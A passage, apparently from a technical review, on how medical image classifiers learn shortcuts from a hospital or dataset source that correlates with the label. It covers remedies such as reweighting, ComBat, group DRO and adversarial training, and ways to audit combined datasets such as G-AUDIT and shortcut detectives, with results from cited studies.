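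If a marker in the corner also revealed the hospital, the classifier could tell a healthy patient at A from a diseased one at B and classify every image correctly. So balancing is safest when the source is easy to identify. Compton and colleagues found weak evidence for this in their X-rays, from one label out of nine. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the atelectasis networks' features identified the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for others. But a network that identifies the hospital in order to correct for it may make errors at a third hospital with an unfamiliar scanner.

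Puli and colleagues propose Nuisance-Randomized Distillation, which has two steps. The developer first makes the source independent of the label, for example with the weights above. The network then learns a summary of the image that predicts the label, and is penalised unless source and label are independent among images with the same summary. Brightness does not meet this condition, but the faint shadow does, because it appears in 60% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals.

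Puli and colleagues prove that a summary that passes always predicts better than chance, however source and label are related where it is used. A summary that fails may do no better than chance. Among summaries that pass, the most informative performs best. Requiring a summary to pass can reduce accuracy. Classifying by the shadow alone gets 75% of the images right, less than classifying by brightness does even after the swap. But the shadow detects 60% of diseased patients at both hospitals, whatever the prevalence at each, whereas brightness detects none at hospital B.

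The method needs a record of the source, or a stand-in for it. In a test on chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues used patches from outside the lungs as the stand-in, and their models predicted pneumonia despite strong spurious correlations in the training data.

### Mixing sources within each class

When each class comes from a different source, two of the four groups contain no images, so reweighting cannot balance them and the developer has to find images for them. Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, tested how much this helps.

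In one experiment, researchers trained two networks to tell MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. In the first training set, every positive slice came from a Duke University collection of cancer patients, and every negative slice came from fastMRI, a collection made for image reconstruction research. For the second set, they added positive slices from fastMRI and negative slices from Duke. They kept the networks and training procedure the same, and tested on MAMA-MIA, a separate collection from several hospitals. Half of the test slices contained a tumour.

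| Training set | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source per class | WaveViT-Small | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| One source per class | EfficientNet-B3 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Mixed | WaveViT-Small | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Mixed | EfficientNet-B3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The networks trained with one source per class labelled almost every slice as containing a tumour. This would happen if they had learned to recognise fastMRI images and labelled everything else positive, much as the COVID-19 networks had done with children's X-rays.

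Mixing weakened the source-label correlation but did not remove it. In the mixed training data, 19,071 of the 21,487 Duke slices were positive (89%), compared with 3,672 of the 9,712 fastMRI slices (38%). A classifier that called every Duke slice positive and every fastMRI slice negative would still have been right 80% of the time, but the networks could now reduce their training error further by learning what a tumour looks like.

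The two training sets also differed in size and in the source of their negatives. The mixed set had 31,199 slices, against roughly 25,000 in the first. More importantly, its added Duke negatives were tumour-free slices from women who had cancer, which is also how Dadrast and Usefi chose the negatives in the test set. The first set's negatives all came from fastMRI's 51 cancer-free patients. Mixing therefore weakened the correlation and also trained the networks on the same distinction they had to make in the test. Training on Duke alone would have helped to separate these effects, because that collection has slices of both kinds and a single source can't predict the label. Dadrast and Usefi don't report such a comparison, so the jump from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9 probably overestimates what breaking the correlation achieves by itself.

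### Making images from different sources look alike

Harmonising means processing images or measurements to remove differences between sources. In its simplest form, every image is given the same size and file format. Dadrast and Usefi resized every slice to 256 by 256 pixels and saved it as a PNG, but the networks trained with one source per class still failed.

Resizing all images to the same dimensions removes the most obvious clue, but an image shrunk from 3,000 pixels still differs in sharpness and noise from one shrunk from 1,000. Converting files to a common format doesn't remove the marks of earlier compression, which also affect detectors of AI-generated images. After Compton and colleagues resized all their X-rays and normalised their brightness, a network could still identify the hospital 97% of the time from a central 64-by-64-pixel square. Their normalisation shifted and scaled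 every image by the same fixed numbers, so it couldn't have removed differences between hospitals.

Intensity matching adjusts each image separately. It might stretch the brightness so that the darkest and brightest few per cent of pixels have standard values, or reshape the whole distribution of brightness to match a reference. This reduces differences in exposure and contrast but leaves the fine texture. In the mammography study, a linear classifier still identified the source dataset almost perfectly after such scaling. Intensity matching can also hide signs of disease. If pneumonia makes a lung whiter overall, giving every X-ray the same distribution of brightness removes part of that sign.

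### How ComBat can remove the disease signal

ComBat is a more ambitious method, which researchers developed for genetic data and later applied to brain scans. It usually works on measurements taken from the images, such as the thickness of a brain region, instead of on pixels. For each measurement it fits a model of the form

measurement = overall average + effect of known patient factors + source shift + source scale × remaining variation

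It then subtracts the source's shift and divides the remaining variation by the source's scale. A Bayesian procedure makes the estimates of shift and scale more stable by pooling information across many measurements, which helps when a source has few patients.

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) explain why harmonisation goes wrong when source and label correlate. ComBat treats any difference between sources as unwanted unless the known patient factors account for it. Suppose a measurement is 10 in every diseased patient and 0 in every healthy one, regardless of scanner. Its average is 4 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B, only because a larger share of A's patients are diseased. If the developer doesn't supply the label, ComBat treats the gap as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 2.5. Diseased patients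 then have 8.5 at A and 11.5 at B (ignoring the scale correction), so ComBat has created a difference between hospitals where none existed. If all the diseased patients were at A and all the healthy ones at B, it would remove the disease signal entirely.

Nieto and colleagues measured this effect with brain scans of healthy people. In one test, they took 200 scans from each of four datasets with non-overlapping age ranges, so the source indicated a person's approximate age. In another, they used two datasets, one of which supplied nearly all the women. For comparison, they repeated both tests on data in which the source was unrelated to age or sex. The table gives the average error in predicted age and the AUC for predicted sex.

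| Processing | Age error, source predicts age | Age error, no link | Sex AUC, source predicts sex | Sex AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 6.3 years | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ComBat without the label | 15.9 years | 6.0 years | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| ComBat with the label | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 0.97 | 0.92 |

When ComBat was not given the label, it left so little information about age that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. The sex AUC may have fallen partly because the model could no longer use the source as a shortcut, as it could with the unprocessed data. But models still scored 0.92 when the source was uninformative, so most of the fall is probably lost biological signal. Where source and label were not linked, ComBat did not harm the predictions but hardly improved them.

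Researchers often avoid the loss by giving ComBat the label as one of the known patient factors. Processing a test image this way requires its true label, which the model is supposed to predict. The resulting scores can look good, but nobody can use the method on a new patient.

PrettYharmonize, the alternative from Nieto and colleagues, processes each test case several times, treating it as if it had a different label each time. One model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the predictions. On simulated data where only source effects predicted the label, it cut balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It also had a low error when predicting age, but some of that improvement may come from the source, because the test scans had the same link between source and age as the training scans.

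### Training for the worst group

Instead of changing the images, a developer can change what the network tries to minimise. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error over all images with the average error of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the maximum over groups of (average error in the group)

During training, the procedure tracks the error in each group and gives more weight to groups with high error. In the two-hospital example, a network that relied on the source would misclassify B's diseased patients, so their weight would rise until the network did better on them. Unlike the weights p(label) / p(label | source), which depend only on how many images each group has, these weights also depend on how hard the group is to classify. This can backfire if a group is hard because its labels are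 wrong.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested group DRO and other remedies on UrbanCars, a dataset of composite photographs. Each photograph shows a car against an urban or rural background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the car's type 95% of the time.

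An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate when test images had the same proportions as the training data, but its accuracy was 69.2 percentage points lower when both cues pointed to the wrong type. Group DRO, given labels for both cues, cut this gap to 16.4 points and lowered accuracy on images with the training proportions to 91.6%. Undersampling every group to the same size cut the gap further, to 6.3 points, but lowered that accuracy to 71.1%, because both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of training images and shrinking every group to that size leaves about 1% of the data.

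### Why hiding the source can hide the disease

Domain-adversarial training tries to make the source unreadable in the network's features. A second network, the adversary, tries to identify the source from these features. The main network adjusts them to predict the label well and to make the adversary fail. Its objective is

label error − λ × the adversary's error in identifying the source

where λ sets how much hiding the source matters. If the main network wins completely, the features have the same distribution in every source, and the adversary can only guess.

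This aim conflicts with accuracy when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. Suppose disease is plainly visible in the image whenever it is present. A feature that detects it perfectly would be present in 40% of A's images and 10% of B's, so it would help the adversary identify the hospital. Even the faint shadow appears in 36% of A's images and 24% of B's. The training objective therefore favours suppressing real signs of disease.

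This can reduce accuracy. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of images, q, as diseased at each. Its error rate at each hospital is then at least the difference between q and the true share, which is 40% at A and 10% at B. Whatever q is, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so they average at least 15%.

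Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a more general limit of this kind in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). When label frequencies differ between datasets, matching the features more closely raises the minimum total error, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) summarises the result.

Matching can also fail when prevalences are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. In one dataset, the numbers run from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the other, they run from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A rule that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is right in both. If the network adds 1 to the first set of numbers and subtracts 1 from the second, both run from 0 to 1 and the source is completely hidden. But every number is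 now positive in one dataset and negative in the other, so no rule can do well in both.

Zhao and colleagues recommend matching the label frequencies as well. With the weights from the start of this section, both hospitals have a prevalence of 25%, so a perfect disease detector no longer reveals the hospital. Alternatively, the adversary can predict the hospital separately among diseased and among healthy images. The shadow is equally common at both hospitals within each group, so the network could keep it.

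### Separating the features for disease and source

Feature disentanglement splits a network's features into two parts, using one to predict the label and the other to predict the source. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the parts, so that the part used to predict the label carries as little information about the source as possible.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several versions of feature disentanglement with balancing and adversarial training. The tasks were to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detect drusen, a type of deposit, in retinal scans. The misleading cues were, respectively, stroke thickness, the patient's sex, and an artificial image filter. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The table shows AUCs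 on test sets in which the cue disagreed with the label in 95% of images.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and balancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
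| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The penalty can use either distance correlation or mutual information to measure dependence. The balancing here repeated images from the rare groups, so it discarded nothing. It was nearly as good as any other method on the digits and X-rays. Disentanglement seemed to add much only on the retinal scans, but the results for balancing there varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

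If differing prevalences were the main obstacle to adversarial training, balancing should have improved it. On the X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but the standard deviation was 0.09, so it is uncertain whether balancing helped. There was no gain on the other two tasks.

Müller and Berens also tested how well another classifier could predict the misleading cue from the part of the features meant for the label. On the X-rays, it identified the patient's sex 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after balancing and 54% after balancing with distance correlation, where chance is 50%. Yet balancing gave almost the same AUC for disease with or without distance correlation. A network can evidently retain information about a cue without relying on it much, so features that reveal the source don't prove that a remedy has failed.

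The mutual-information method took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with six for ordinary training and three for distance correlation with balancing. On the digits it took over eight hours instead of about a minute, because it has to train an extra network to estimate the dependence.

The remedies made little difference on the digits until the cue agreed with the label more than 85% of the time, and on the retinal scans until about 90%, although several helped with the X-rays at weaker correlations. The COVID-19 training sets had correlations at least as strong as the 95% tested here, but the correlation is usually much weaker when each hospital supplies both classes, so these methods may help less there. None of the three cues was the source of the image. A hospital leaves many traces in an image, which may be harder for a network to separate from disease than a single artificial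 filter.

### Learning features from cleaner data

A developer who can't balance the main dataset may have a smaller or related one without the unwanted correlation. Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network to detect pneumonia in such data. They then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure, using data in which heart failure was unusually common among older patients. They reasoned that the pneumonia features would describe the lungs and contain little information about age. On test data without the skew, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The data came from only 1,296 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide (0.73 to 0.92 and 0.54 to 0.77).

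This may work less well for source than for age. Even when Compton and colleagues trained networks on data from a single hospital, the networks' features separated the hospitals, and a new last layer trained on pooled data could use that information. In the mammography study, freezing the encoder didn't prevent the loss of performance.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, train a "teacher" network on a small, carefully balanced subset. A "student" network then learns from the full, skewed dataset and is penalised when its predictions at several layers differ from the teacher's. They report that the student often performed nearly as well as a network trained on unbiased data. The student's images need no labels for the shortcut, but someone still has to choose the teacher's images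 well enough to exclude the shortcut.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Training data usually contain more than one misleading cue. Li and colleagues showed what happens when a developer knows about only one of them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks lost on UrbanCars images when just one cue was misleading, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Method | Cue labelled in training | Loss, misleading background | Loss, misleading object |
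|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Undersampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 |
| Undersampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Once the background stopped predicting the label, the networks relied more on the object, which was the easiest remaining cue. Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had the same problem. The network learned the background first and the object slightly later, so one such method, EIIL, suppressed the background if it examined the network after one pass through the data and the object if it did so after two.

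Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, was the only one that reduced both losses by a large amount without labels for either cue. It trains several final layers, each on images with a different cue altered, and combines their predictions. The remaining losses were 2.1 and 2.7 points, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 96.7%. However, the developer has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

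Li and colleagues found a similar cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese with the name or contact details of a carton factory, probably because the photographs come from factories' web pages. Putting a similar watermark on every test image reduced a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When the researchers retrained the final layer on images with altered textures or backgrounds, the watermark's effect on the carton class rose from 30 to 36 percentage points. This increase amounts to only three of the class's 50 test images, so the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

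For pooled data, this is a reason to label images by source instead of by individual traces. If a hospital's marker is cropped out, the network can still use the contrast and noise of that hospital's images. Balancing by hospital weakens the link between the label and all of these traces. But it doesn't remove correlations within a hospital, such as the one between ward and pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and a network may then rely on those more.

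### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must know | Cost or requirement in data |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Source and label of every training image | Discards images, up to 99% when some groups are very rare |
| Weighting or repeating images | Source and label of every training image | Discards none, but relies heavily on the rare groups |
| Mixing sources within classes | Which groups are empty or small | New images for those groups, labelled by the same rules |
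| Resizing and intensity matching | Nothing about source or label | No images, but possibly some signs of disease |
| ComBat | Source of every image, including new ones | Enough images per source to estimate its effect, and similar prevalences |
| Group DRO | Group of every training image | Enough images in the smallest group to learn from |
| Adversarial training and disentanglement | Source of every training image | Both labels in every source, preferably balanced |
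| Nuisance-Randomized Distillation | Source, or a stand-in such as patches outside the lungs | Both labels in every source |
| Frozen features or a teacher network | Which data are free of the shortcut | A related or smaller dataset without it |

ComBat is harder to use at a new hospital than the other methods, because it has to estimate the hospital's effect before it can process a patient's scan. Most of the others use the source only during training.

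Boland and colleagues regard the need for labels as the main practical obstacle to many of these methods, since hospitals record different information and nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance. The source dataset or hospital is usually the easiest label to record, because a developer who downloads four collections knows which one each file came from. The files may not record the scanner, ward or original website, and a developer can't balance the data on these without that information.

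## 2023 to 2026: auditing a combined dataset before training

Most of these methods help only a developer who has noticed that the source predicts the label. Counting the images with each label in each source may be enough to reveal this, and the best time to count is before training, while the developer can still change the data.

### A table of source against label

The simplest audit is a table with a row for each source and a column for each label. For the two hospitals, A's row has 400 diseased and 600 healthy images, and B's has 100 and 900. If source and label were unrelated, each row would have 250 and 750. The chi-squared statistic squares the difference between each count and its expected value, divides by the expected value and adds up the results:

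χ² = 150²/250 + 150²/750 + 150²/250 + 150²/750 = 240

This number grows with the size of the dataset, so it doesn't measure how strong the link is. Cramér's V does, on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))) = √(240 / 2,000) = 0.35

n is the number of images, and k is the smaller of the number of sources and the number of labels. Mutual information, which was 0.09 bits in this example, can serve the same purpose. Dividing it by the average of the source's entropy (1 bit) and the label's entropy (0.811 bits) gives about 0.10, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

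Both measures usually come out slightly above zero even when source and label are unrelated, because random counts rarely match the expected counts exactly. With 2,000 images, chance adds an average of about 0.0004 bits of mutual information for two sources and 0.018 bits for fifty. Developers therefore have to correct for chance when they compare attributes with different numbers of categories.

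The same kind of table works for other recorded facts, such as the scanner or the patient's age. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* distinguishes natural links from warning signs. For example, the mix of diagnoses may change with patients' age, but the mix of slide scanners should not.

Such a table reveals a problem in a real dataset, ISIC 2019. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration released its 25,331 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) for a competition. The dataset merges three collections. HAM10000, from Vienna and Queensland, has 10,015 images, and BCN20000, from Barcelona, has 12,413, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. The remaining 2,903 are from MSK, the collection of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

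*AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* gives the number of images per diagnosis in ISIC 2019, and *Decoding skin cancer classification* gives it for HAM10000. Subtracting one from the other produces a table of source against label:

| Diagnosis | HAM10000 | BCN20000 and MSK |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,113 (11%) | 3,409 (22%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 (5%) | 2,809 (18%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | No such class | 628 (4%) |
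| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 327 (3%) | 540 (4%) |
| Moles | 6,705 (67%) | 6,170 (40%) |
| Other benign lesions | 1,356 (14%) | 1,760 (11%) |
| All | 10,015 | 15,316 |

If the three carcinomas and melanomas in the top rows count as malignant, so do 16% of HAM10000's images, compared with 45% of the rest. Cramér's V is 0.29, not far below its value for the two hospitals. The labels also differ in meaning. HAM10000 puts some very early carcinomas in the same class as actinic keratosis, and *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026) counts all actinic keratosis in ISIC 2019 as cancer. Under that definition, the shares are 20% and 48%, so the gap remains.

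One group is empty because every image labelled as squamous cell carcinoma comes from outside HAM10000. A classifier trained to give all eight diagnoses could learn never to diagnose squamous cell carcinoma in images that resemble HAM10000's.

### Measuring utility and detectability

A table of counts covers only one of the two conditions for harm, because it can't show whether a network could detect the source from the pixels. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presented a way to measure both conditions for any recorded attribute, such as the source, the patient's sex or the presence of a ruler in the photograph.

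Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

Detectability takes more work. The auditor divides the dataset into three parts, trains a network on two of them to predict the attribute from the image, and applies it to the third. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives a prediction for every image from a network that did not train on it. The auditor then measures how much information the predictions carry about the true attribute among images with the same label:

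detectability = H(prediction | label) − H(prediction | attribute, label)

Pavlak and colleagues adjust both measures for entropy and chance, so that attributes with different numbers of categories are easier to compare.

The example of the two hospitals shows why the second formula has to include the label. Suppose disease is visible in the images, but the pixels contain no trace of the hospital. Of the 500 diseased images, 400 come from A, and of the 1,500 healthy ones, 900 come from B. A network that predicts "A" for every diseased image and "B" for every healthy one is correct 65% of the time. Detectability is still zero, because the network gives the same answer for all images with the same label. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy would wrongly conclude that the images reveal the hospital.

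Pavlak and colleagues produced this effect with real networks. They invented an attribute and assigned it more often to malignant lesions, without changing the pixels. When the attribute was linked strongly enough to malignancy, networks predicted it well above chance. The confidence interval for detectability included zero in every case.

Conditioning on the label could also have hidden visible traces, so the researchers added random noise to some images regardless of diagnosis. Networks detected the noise perfectly down to a standard deviation of 0.05, with detectability of at least 0.997. At 0.01, the AUC fell to 0.71 and detectability to 0.05, but a permutation test still identified the noise as detectable. This test compares the real result with results obtained after repeatedly shuffling the attribute among similar images, which leaves only associations with the predictions that are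 due to chance or the label.

### Whether the two measures predict harm

To test whether the measures predict damage, the researchers removed repeated images of the same lesion from HAM10000 and added artificial artefacts to the remaining images. They varied the type of artefact and how strongly it correlated with malignancy. They then trained classifiers to detect malignant lesions and tested each one twice, once with the artefact distributed as in training and once with it on every benign image and no malignant ones.

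The permutation test found the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations. The four misses all involved very light compression, which hardly affected the classifiers either. In general, the higher an artefact's utility, the more AUC the classifier lost. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This is good evidence that the measures are useful for ranking risks, at least for artefacts that researchers insert one at a time.

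Pavlak and colleagues also audited HAM10000's own attributes. They ranked image source as the most concerning, followed by skin colour, rulers and purple surgical ink marks. They excluded age, sex and the lesion's position on the body from this ranking because doctors legitimately use them.

### From utility to a worst-case loss

Two years later, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and tables of patient data and called it G-AUDIT. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study (ICT Health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026).

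G-AUDIT accounts for the label differently. The auditor trains a separate network for each label instead of one per attribute, so no network can use the difference between diseased and healthy images. The auditor then combines all the predictions and measures their mutual information with the attribute.

Combining the predictions can reintroduce information from the label. If the pixels contained no trace of the hospital, a network trained on diseased images would probably always answer "A", and one trained on healthy images "B", because those are the more common answers in their training data. Their combined predictions would again be right 65% of the time. Giving both hospitals equal weight in training would prevent this. So would measuring the information separately within each label, as the 2023 method does. The false signal can't contain more information than the attribute shares with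 the label, so it matters little for an attribute with low utility and high detectability.

An audit doesn't always need to condition on the label. A disease changes how an X-ray looks, but when a model predicts death from a patient's condition, the condition affects the outcome. Drenkow and colleagues explain that conditioning on the outcome in such cases can create a false link. Among patients who died, those without trauma wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

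G-AUDIT's main addition is an estimate of how much an attribute could affect a model's performance, since a utility of 0.05 means little to a developer or doctor. The auditor gives every image an artificial attribute with two values that initially match the label, and makes it visible with a mark such as a watermark in a fixed position. The auditor then flips the attribute in a random share of images to weaken its link to the label. If both labels are equally common, flipping 37% of the values leaves a utility of about 0.05.

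The auditor then trains a classifier on these images and tests it on two sets, one with the same link and one where the mark always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC is the worst-case loss for that utility. The auditor repeats the procedure with different shares of flipped values to produce a curve, and can read the loss for each real attribute from it.

The same calculation is possible by hand for the two hospitals. The classifier that uses both the shadow and the source has an AUC of 0.79 on the pooled data. If every diseased patient came from B and every healthy one from A, its AUC would fall to 0.24, a loss of 0.55. The loss is large partly because the shadow is a weak sign of disease. A classifier with a perfect sign would lose nothing, so the same utility can lead to very different losses in different tasks.

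Drenkow and colleagues describe the result as an approximate upper bound. Real losses should usually be smaller, because a fixed watermark is easier to detect than most real attributes and very few hospitals would have the link completely reversed. But the curve comes from one type of network and one type of mark, and it covers only one attribute at a time, while a real dataset could contain several misleading cues that fail together.

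### The skin-lesion audit

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, with malignant or benign as the label. They excluded images with any missing attribute. The last column gives the networks' macro-averaged F1 score for predicting each attribute without conditioning on the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
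| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Year, image height and image width had the highest utility and detectability, and the worst-case loss at their level of utility was about 0.2. Skin colour was fairly detectable but unrelated to malignancy in this dataset, so a classifier would gain nothing from it. F1 scores alone would have been misleading, since they rank sex well above image width. This is probably because sex has two categories and width has many, some of them rare.

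The year and dimensions of an image can reveal the camera or the clinic, though neither is a plausible sign of cancer. In ISIC 2019, the dimensions largely identify the collection. *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021) reports that HAM10000's images are 600 by 450 pixels and BCN20000's are 1,024 by 1,024, while MSK's vary. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021) also gives one size for HAM10000 and various sizes for MSK. A height of 450 pixels is therefore strong evidence that an image comes from HAM10000, where malignant lesions are much less common.

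The counts in the earlier table suggest that the collection an image comes from explains most of the result. Knowing only whether an image comes from HAM10000 gives 0.067 bits of information about malignancy, or about 0.07 after dividing by the average entropy. The utilities of height and width should be somewhat lower on that scale, because attributes with many values usually have higher entropy.

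The researchers had resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels, so the networks in the audit never received the original dimensions. They must have used other differences between the collections, such as traces of the resizing, the camera or the way each clinic frames a lesion. Repeated photographs could also have helped. *Learning to Refer* (2026) found that in a common training and test split of ISIC 2019, 6,102 training images, about a third, showed a lesion that also appeared in the test set. If an audit puts photographs of the same lesion in different parts, its networks may recognise the lesion and infer the source from it. Repeated photographs are unlikely to fully explain a detectability near 0.87.

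ICT Health describes a similar case with two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A classifier could therefore treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer, then fail on a smartphone photograph.

Drenkow and colleagues' audit of language in medical notes also found that a source-like attribute, the medical specialty in which a note originated, had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. An audit limited to legally protected characteristics would have missed this attribute.

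### Shortcut detectives

Unlike G-AUDIT, which trains networks on the dataset being audited, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks on other data, each to respond to one named property. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, they used these "shortcut detectives" to check COVID-19 X-ray datasets for differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with each hospital's equipment and software.

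The researchers started with 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and split them at random into two halves. They changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since all the X-rays were normal and the split was random, contrast was the only useful difference. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness.

Each detective then had to pass two tests before use, both on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in the US, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months. In the first test, a detective should not be able to separate the two classes in the original images, because one that could might be responding to the disease. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 across five types of network, where 0.5 is chance. In the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, and the detectives separated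 the classes perfectly.

The results for four COVID-19 datasets were as follows. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction indicates a difference between the classes.

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencian region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (many US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, the public training set behind COVID-Net, had grown to about 30,000 images by then. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it contained both shortcuts and that the other three datasets contained neither. The small deviations from 0.5 in those three are statistically significant in several cases, but no larger than the ones the detectives produced in the first test. It is safer to say that any differences in contrast or sharpness are slight than that there are none. The Valencian result doesn't contradict the earlier findings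 of DeGrave and colleagues, because they had combined that region's COVID-19 images with negatives from a different collection, while here both classes came from 11 hospitals during the first months of the pandemic.

Zhang and colleagues also trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx classifier's AUC fell from 1.00 on its own test set to between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three datasets in the table. The Henry Ford classifier's AUC was 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the others. The audit had correctly identified COVIDx as the dataset that would produce a poor classifier. However, COVIDx's classes came from different collections, so contrast and sharpness may have caused only part of the drop.

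An audit can detect only the kinds of features it was designed to check, so a dataset could pass both audits and still contain markers, borders or compression artifacts that reveal an image's source. The method's advantage is that it needs only the images and their labels, with no record of the source or scanner.

The detectives also distinguished real X-rays from those produced by RoentGen, an image generator. The contrast detective separated them with an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95. A developer who used generated images to fill a rare class would therefore be adding a source that differs detectably from the real images.

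### Scanning simple image properties

Some image properties are simple enough to calculate without training a network. Cleanlab, an open-source package for finding faults in datasets, has a tool that compares seven of them with the labels: darkness, brightness, blur, image size, aspect ratio, lack of colour and low information content. Aditya and Snorrason demonstrate the tool in *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, using photographs of chicken wings and French fries. They darkened the chicken wing photographs and trained a classifier on the altered dataset. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 50%, compared with about 75% for a classifier trained on the original images.

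The tool scores each property, and a lower score means a closer link with the label. The researchers had changed only the darkness, which scored 0.03, but information content and brightness also scored low, at 0.09 and 0.22, compared with about 0.5 for image size and lack of colour. Several low scores can have a single cause, so an auditor shouldn't assume they are separate problems.

The scores come from the images and labels, not from the trained classifier. Aditya and Snorrason treat the low darkness score as a sign of what the classifier relied on, but the drop in accuracy is the evidence for that. Their example is also easy to detect because they darkened every image in one class. A scan of average brightness would miss a marker in the corner or a pattern of noise.

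*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a more specialised tool built using data from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes text and markers, crops empty borders and flags suspicious images for a radiologist to review. An interactive report lets developers plot the results against the information recorded in each file.

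On images from outside its training data, AutoQC removed all text and markers from 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. But it caught only 34% of poor-quality images. It missed flaws such as scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one of the datasets. With those images excluded, it caught all the remaining poor-quality ones, including those with too little contrast or too much sharpness. A tool like this can therefore miss the flaws that distinguish one source from another.

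### Classifying patches of background

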